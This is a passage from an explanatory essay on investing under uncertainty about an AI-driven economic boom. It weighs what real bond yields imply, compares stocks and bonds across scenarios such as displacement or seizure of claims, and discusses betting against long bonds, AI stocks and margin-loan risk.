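| 0% | 25% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 50% |
| 2% | 9% | 32% |
| 3% | None | 9% |

Nobody observes the figure in the first column. The long-run average of the ten-year real yield is 0.99%, according to YCharts, which would point to even odds of a boom or extinction within thirty years. But that average includes the years after 2008, when central banks held rates unusually low. Wachter and Wachter's model gives a safe rate of 3.63% without any AI at all, which is higher than either actual yield and leaves no room for a boom. The same yields are therefore compatible with a 50% chance and with no chance. (The 1.6% yield of 2022 allowed about 16% in the 1% row, so it was never strong evidence against a modest probability.)

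The 1.7-point rise in yields since 2022 is just as ambiguous. Any one of three changes could explain all of it: the chance of a boom or extinction within thirty years rising from zero to about 40%, a certain and permanent increase in growth of 1.7 points a year (at γ = 1), or investors demanding 1.7 points more to hold long-term government debt.

Yields could also understate the probability of a boom. A small risk of economic disaster can cancel the effect of a likely boom on yields, and so can savers' fear of losing their income to AI. That fear had some basis in 2026, when American workers' share of income was by some measures the lowest on record, according to Phillips.

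Near-certainty of a boom or extinction is much harder to fit with the data. If investors saw a 90% chance of either within thirty years, the real yield without that prospect would have to be about −4.4%, unless fear of a disaster or of displacement was holding yields down. The returns investors wanted also rose too little at longer horizons for them to have been confident of a boom. They wanted a real return of 2.8% a year for the next two years and about 3.5% a year for 2036 to 2056. If they had been sure that 30% growth would start in the mid-2030s and that they would share in it, the second figure would have been closer to 31%.

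## Choosing between stocks and bonds across the scenarios

The yields of December 2026 are consistent with anything from no chance of a boom to a substantial one, so anyone preparing for a boom has to rely largely on their own beliefs. A market price reflects the beliefs and circumstances of everyone who trades, weighted toward those with the most money. One person can differ from that average in what they expect, how a boom would affect them, or both.

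In the earlier two-state example, with γ at 1 and even odds of a tenfold boom, the bond cost 55 cents and the stock $1. Suppose an investor would share in the boom like everyone else but is 90% sure it is coming. To this investor, the bond is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 cents, and the stock is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10, or $1, the same as its price. The investor has a strong reason to sell bonds but no reason to buy more stock, despite thinking a boom is much more likely than market prices imply.

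Suppose someone agrees with the market about the odds but would lose their job to AI, halving their consumption in the boom. The bond is worth $1.50 to them and the stock $10.50. Both are bargains at the market price, but the stock is a much bigger bargain.

Eden, a biotech investor, and Mowshowitz, a former trader, reason in the same way in the 2023 forum dialogue about investing for AGI. Mowshowitz suggests asking in which futures money would be most valuable to its owner. Money is useless if everyone dies or a revolution cancels old claims, and perhaps unnecessary if everything becomes abundant, but it matters a great deal if people without capital get left behind.

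### Five outcomes in thirty years

Suppose an investor can buy an inflation-linked zero-coupon bond that pays $100 in thirty years. At the TIPS yield of 3.31%, it costs about $38. The investor could instead put the $38 in a broad stock index and reinvest the dividends. Every number in the table except the bond's price is made up for illustration.

| Outcome | Stock pays | Bond pays | Investor's other income (no boom = 1) | Value of an extra dollar, γ = 1 | Value of an extra dollar, γ = 2 | Probability if property is secure | Probability if property is insecure |
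|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boom | $100 | $100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Widely shared boom | $1,000 | $100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20% | 20% |
| Boom that displaces the investor | $300 | $100 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 15% | 5% |
| Boom in which someone seizes shares but honours debts | $0 | $100 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5% | 15% |
| Loss of all claims | $0 | $0 | – | – | – | 10% | 10% |

The stock pays less in the displacing boom than in the shared one because founders and private companies take more of the gains. Without a boom, it pays the same as the bond. Stocks normally earn more than bonds to compensate for the risk of an ordinary crash, but the table leaves out both the extra return and the risk.

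The calculation works as in the two-state example. With secure property and γ at 1, the stock is worth 50 + 20 + 90, or $160, and the bond is worth 50 + 2 + 30 + 10, or $92. (These are dollars received in the no-boom outcome.)

| Beliefs | γ | Value of stock | Value of bond | Best share of savings in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property is secure | 1 | $160 | $92 | 100% |
| Property is secure | 2 | $232 | $130 | 68% |
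| Property is insecure | 1 | $100 | $92 | 53% |
| Property is insecure | 2 | $112 | $130 | 0% |

The two values apply to a first small purchase. The last column is for someone who cannot borrow and has larger savings, which would raise their no-boom income by 50% if held entirely in bonds. The more this investor moves into stocks, the poorer a seizure would leave them, and the more valuable their remaining bonds become to them. So the best choice can be a mixture even where the stock is worth more at first.

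Stocks and bonds pay the same if there is no boom or if all claims are lost, so these two of the five outcomes do not affect the ranking.

The split of probability between displacement and seizure matters far more. The investor is equally poor in both scenarios, but keeps their shares under displacement and loses them under seizure. Moving ten percentage points of probability from displacement to seizure cuts the stock's lead over the bond from $68 to $8 at γ = 1, and puts the bond ahead at γ = 2.

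The size of the shared boom hardly matters to a cautious investor. With insecure property and γ at 2, the bond would be worth slightly more than the stock even if the stock paid $10,000 in the shared boom. But the stock would be the better choice again if the chance that new rulers would honour the bond fell below about 70%.

The ranking also depends on how stocks do if there is no boom. If stocks returned 5% a year after inflation, $38 would grow to $163, and the stock would be the better choice in all four cases. If today's prices proved too high and the stock paid only $80, the bond would be the better choice in both of the insecure cases.

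A donor who has the most use for money during a boom might value an extra dollar in the shared boom at far more than the one cent in the table. If the donor values it at more than 11 cents, the stock is the better choice even with insecure property and γ at 2.

### Why higher rates cut bond holdings most

A reader of the forum post by Chow and colleagues asked why rising interest rates should be a reason to avoid bonds in particular. Higher rates reduce the present value of every future payment, and a stock's payments mostly come later than a bond's. Perhaps someone who expects higher rates should hold less of both and more cash.

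The reader then proposed an answer, using a formula by the economist Robert Merton for the share of savings to put in a risky asset:

share = (expected return − interest rate) / (γ × variance)

The interest rate here is what the investor expects to earn on short-term loans over the whole period. Suppose stocks have an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 18%, short-term loans pay 3%, and γ is 2. The best share in stocks is 0.04 / (2 × 0.18²), or 62%. If faster growth raises both the expected return on stocks and the interest rate by three percentage points, the gap between them is still four points, so the best share doesn't change.

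A long bond's return does not rise, because the buyer locks it in at purchase. Suppose it is 4%, with a standard deviation of 12%. Considering the bond on its own, the best share of the portfolio to hold in it is 35% when short-term loans pay 3%. When they pay 6%, the best share is −69%, which means the investor would do best to short the bond.

Chow and colleagues agreed with this reasoning, but said that the two effects on stocks need not cancel. If the return on stocks rose by one percentage point while the interest rate rose by three, the best share in stocks would fall from 62% to 31%. The reader added that the prospect of a boom probably makes stocks more volatile. If the standard deviation were 25% instead of 18%, the best share would fall from 62% to 32% even if the gap in returns did not change.

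The reader thought this meant taking less risk overall, since one of the two main assets had become worse. Chow and colleagues disagreed, replying that an investor who can bet against bonds has gained an opportunity. They added that bad news for long-term bonds does not necessarily favour stocks, since it could be a reason to buy short-term bonds or save less. The reader doubted that a large bet against bonds would make sense unless investors were likely to change their expectations soon.

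The argument applies only to investors who disagree with the market. If everyone expected short-term rates to reach 6%, long bonds would already be cheap enough to yield about 6%.

### Avoiding long bonds, or betting against them

The mildest position is to hold no long-term bonds and keep spare cash in Treasury bills or similar short-term loans. Eden and Mowshowitz both favour this, and Mowshowitz complains of having to keep explaining that the risk to avoid is a rise in interest rates. Mowshowitz also likes owing money at a fixed rate, and had a cheap fixed-rate mortgage that would have been a good trade without AI and was a better one because of it.

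A new mortgage was a less attractive trade by late 2026, when mortgage rates were above 7.3% and the ten-year Treasury yield was about 5% (Brady, 2026, *The stock market faces a worrying scenario*). Someone who borrowed $300,000 and put it into Treasuries would have lost about $6,900 a year while waiting for rates to rise.

Taking on fixed-rate debt is also a bet on the borrower's own income. For the investor in the table, a promise to pay $100 is a burden of $92 at γ = 1 and $130 at γ = 2, compared with $100 if there were no chance of a boom or a loss of claims. The more cautious borrower (γ = 2) is worse off because they would still owe the debt after losing their job to AI.

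Chow and colleagues go further and suggest betting that real rates will rise, for example by selling borrowed long-term bonds and buying them back later at a lower price. They calculate that a three-percentage-point rise would cut the value of a fund with a duration of 20 years by 60%. They get this figure by multiplying 20 by 3, which overstates the loss for such a large rise. A single payment due in 20 years would lose about 45% of its value.

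The bet against long-term bonds, proposed in January 2023, has done well. A thirty-year inflation-linked zero-coupon bond bought at the end of 2022, when the yield was 1.6%, would have lost about 31% of its real value by December 2026. Someone who had bet against it would have made money whether or not AI caused the loss.

They also suggest borrowing now and spending the money, perhaps on AI safety. In their example, a person sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year. A $10 loan at zero interest costs this person only $5 on average, since by their estimate they have a 50% chance of dying before they repay it, and they would gain by borrowing at any rate below 100%. Unlike a bet against bonds, this works even if other investors never change their minds. But a borrower who is wrong about extinction is left with a debt and nothing to repay it from.

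Noah Kreutter, the third investor in the dialogue, proposes a more cautious version of the bet, in which an investor buys ten-year bonds and sells twenty-year ones, with at most twice as much money in the first as in the second. At a two-to-one ratio, gains on one side roughly offset losses on the other if all yields move together. The trade makes money if yields rise only for the more distant years, as they would if investors came to expect a boom starting in ten years.

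### Broad stocks and AI stocks

Eden mainly recommends a broad index fund. Nobody knows which companies will gain most, and an index fund automatically holds more of the winners as they grow and less of the losers as they shrink. Mowshowitz accepts more concentration and thinks it reasonable for a young person to hold 5% or even 10% of their savings in Google.

Vanguard's *Portfolio construction* (2026) recommends moving some money from companies that build AI to cheaper shares and shares outside the United States. Vanguard thinks cheaper shares would fall less if AI disappointed, and it expects companies that use AI to gain more in the long run than those that build it. Joseph Davis, Vanguard's chief economist, argues in Arab News' *What the conventional economic wisdom is missing* that electricity followed this pattern, and that manufacturers and service companies eventually benefited most.

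Vanguard sells both stock and bond funds, so it earns fees from the mix it recommends. Its advice is also for a much smaller boom, since US growth in Davis's "AI-wins" scenario passes 3% by 2030, a tenth of the threshold for explosive growth. Companies that use AI may do well at that pace, but if AI could do nearly all work, new rivals could use it to replace them.

Other people want more AI shares than the index holds, as insurance against losing their jobs. Chen's model supports this, although listed shares cannot replace all the income a household would lose. The insurance suits someone like a translator, whose pay is likely to fall if AI does well. It does not suit employees of AI companies, because they already gain if AI succeeds. Fortune (2026) notes that a young employee's salary, bonus, career and shares may all depend on the same bet. Such an employee mainly needs protection against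 AI's failure, which bonds can provide.

For many young people, future earnings are worth more than their savings. Kreutter advises earning as much as possible early rather than spending years on a qualification that may never pay off. In Of Dollars And Data's *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World*, the blogger Nick Maggiulli lists three possible responses: owning the "robots", protecting your labour instead of your portfolio, or staying the course. According to Morningstar's *Nick Maggiulli*, he is an executive at Ritholtz Wealth Management, so he also works for a firm that sells investment services.

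### Keeping safe bonds

The case for bonds is that AI may lower interest rates for years, or may disappoint. PIMCO, which manages bond funds, writes that AI may be "bond-bullish over the medium term" because people may save more as a precaution and public finances may improve. Its evidence is that a measure of distant real interest rates fell by a total of about one percentage point on 43 days when companies released important AI models.

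The same measure rose by about one point overall since January 2023, so it must have risen by about two points on the other days. Investors who held long bonds over that period lost money from the rise in rates. Even if PIMCO is right about the effect of AI, other forces had about twice the effect in the opposite direction.

Davis gives a different reason for holding bonds. If AI disappoints and government debt keeps growing, the Federal Reserve will probably keep short-term rates high to fight inflation, and the interest will partly make up for poor stock returns. This is a better argument for short-term bonds than for long-term ones.

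In July 2026 Vanguard also said that bonds were offering perhaps their strongest protection in years against a fall in stocks. When the S&P 500 fell 3.7% on 20 November, the ten-year Treasury yield dropped from 5.04% to 4.93%, according to AsiaOne's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026). A ten-year Treasury would have gained a little under 1%, so someone with equal amounts in each would have made back about a quarter of their stock losses.

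The S&P 500 was down more than 11% from its October high, but the ten-year Treasury yield was still near 5%. "There should be a flight to safety and I don't see it," Bruce Lee, who runs a wealth management firm, told Brady. Brady notes that foreign buyers had bought far fewer Treasuries in 2026 than the year before. But bonds could still be useful without rising much, because their owners collected interest, avoided the fall in stocks, and could sell some bonds to buy shares at lower prices.

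### Right about AI but too early

An investor can be right about the long run and still lose everything before then, especially when investing with borrowed money. Suppose an investor has $100 and borrows $100 from a broker to buy $200 of shares. If the shares fall by a third, they are worth $133, and the investor's stake after subtracting the loan is $33, or a quarter of their value. A quarter is the usual US minimum. If the stake falls below that, the broker makes a margin call and will sell the shares unless the investor adds cash.

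Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, a similar company, fell by half or more between 6 October and 5 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The investor in the example would have had nothing left after a month. The same report quotes a fund manager who had no doubt that AI would transform the world but did not think every AI share was priced appropriately.

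A single company's stock can also fall for reasons specific to that company, such as its chief executive leaving after a scandal.

EconoTimes' *Treasury Yields and Fed Policy Test U.S. Stock Rebound* (2026) reports that by 1 December the S&P 500 had recovered nearly 7% from its November low. An investor without debts could wait for this recovery, but one whose broker had sold at the bottom missed it. No one could have known that it would come so soon. Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026) reports that during the sell-off a Morgan Stanley broker tried to reassure clients that only five of the last 15 such falls since 1983 had turned into bear markets. That still implies a one-in-three chance of a much deeper fall, which would not reassure an investor with a margin loan.

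A boom could make such loans more dangerous. Brokers charge a short-term interest rate, which should rise in a boom. Eden points out that at a rate of 50%, the investor with $100 of their own and $100 of debt would pay half their own capital in interest every year. If AI trading systems caused a sudden crash of 75%, the $200 of shares would be worth $50, and the investor would still owe the broker $100.

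Betting against bonds carries the same risk. Ten-year yields fell by one point in late 2023. An equal fall in the thirty-year yield raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about a third, so someone who had bet three times their capital against such bonds would have lost all of it. Long-term yields were above 5% in late 2026, but this investor would have had no money left to profit from that. Mowshowitz calls this the worst case. Eden would bet against bonds only once a boom was visibly under way, but by then much of the fall in their price would probably have happened.

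Kreutter prefers call options, which give their owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a set date. The owner can lose only what they paid for the option and never faces a margin call. But options expire, usually within a few years, and the owner of one that expires in 2028 gains nothing from it if the boom begins in 2030.
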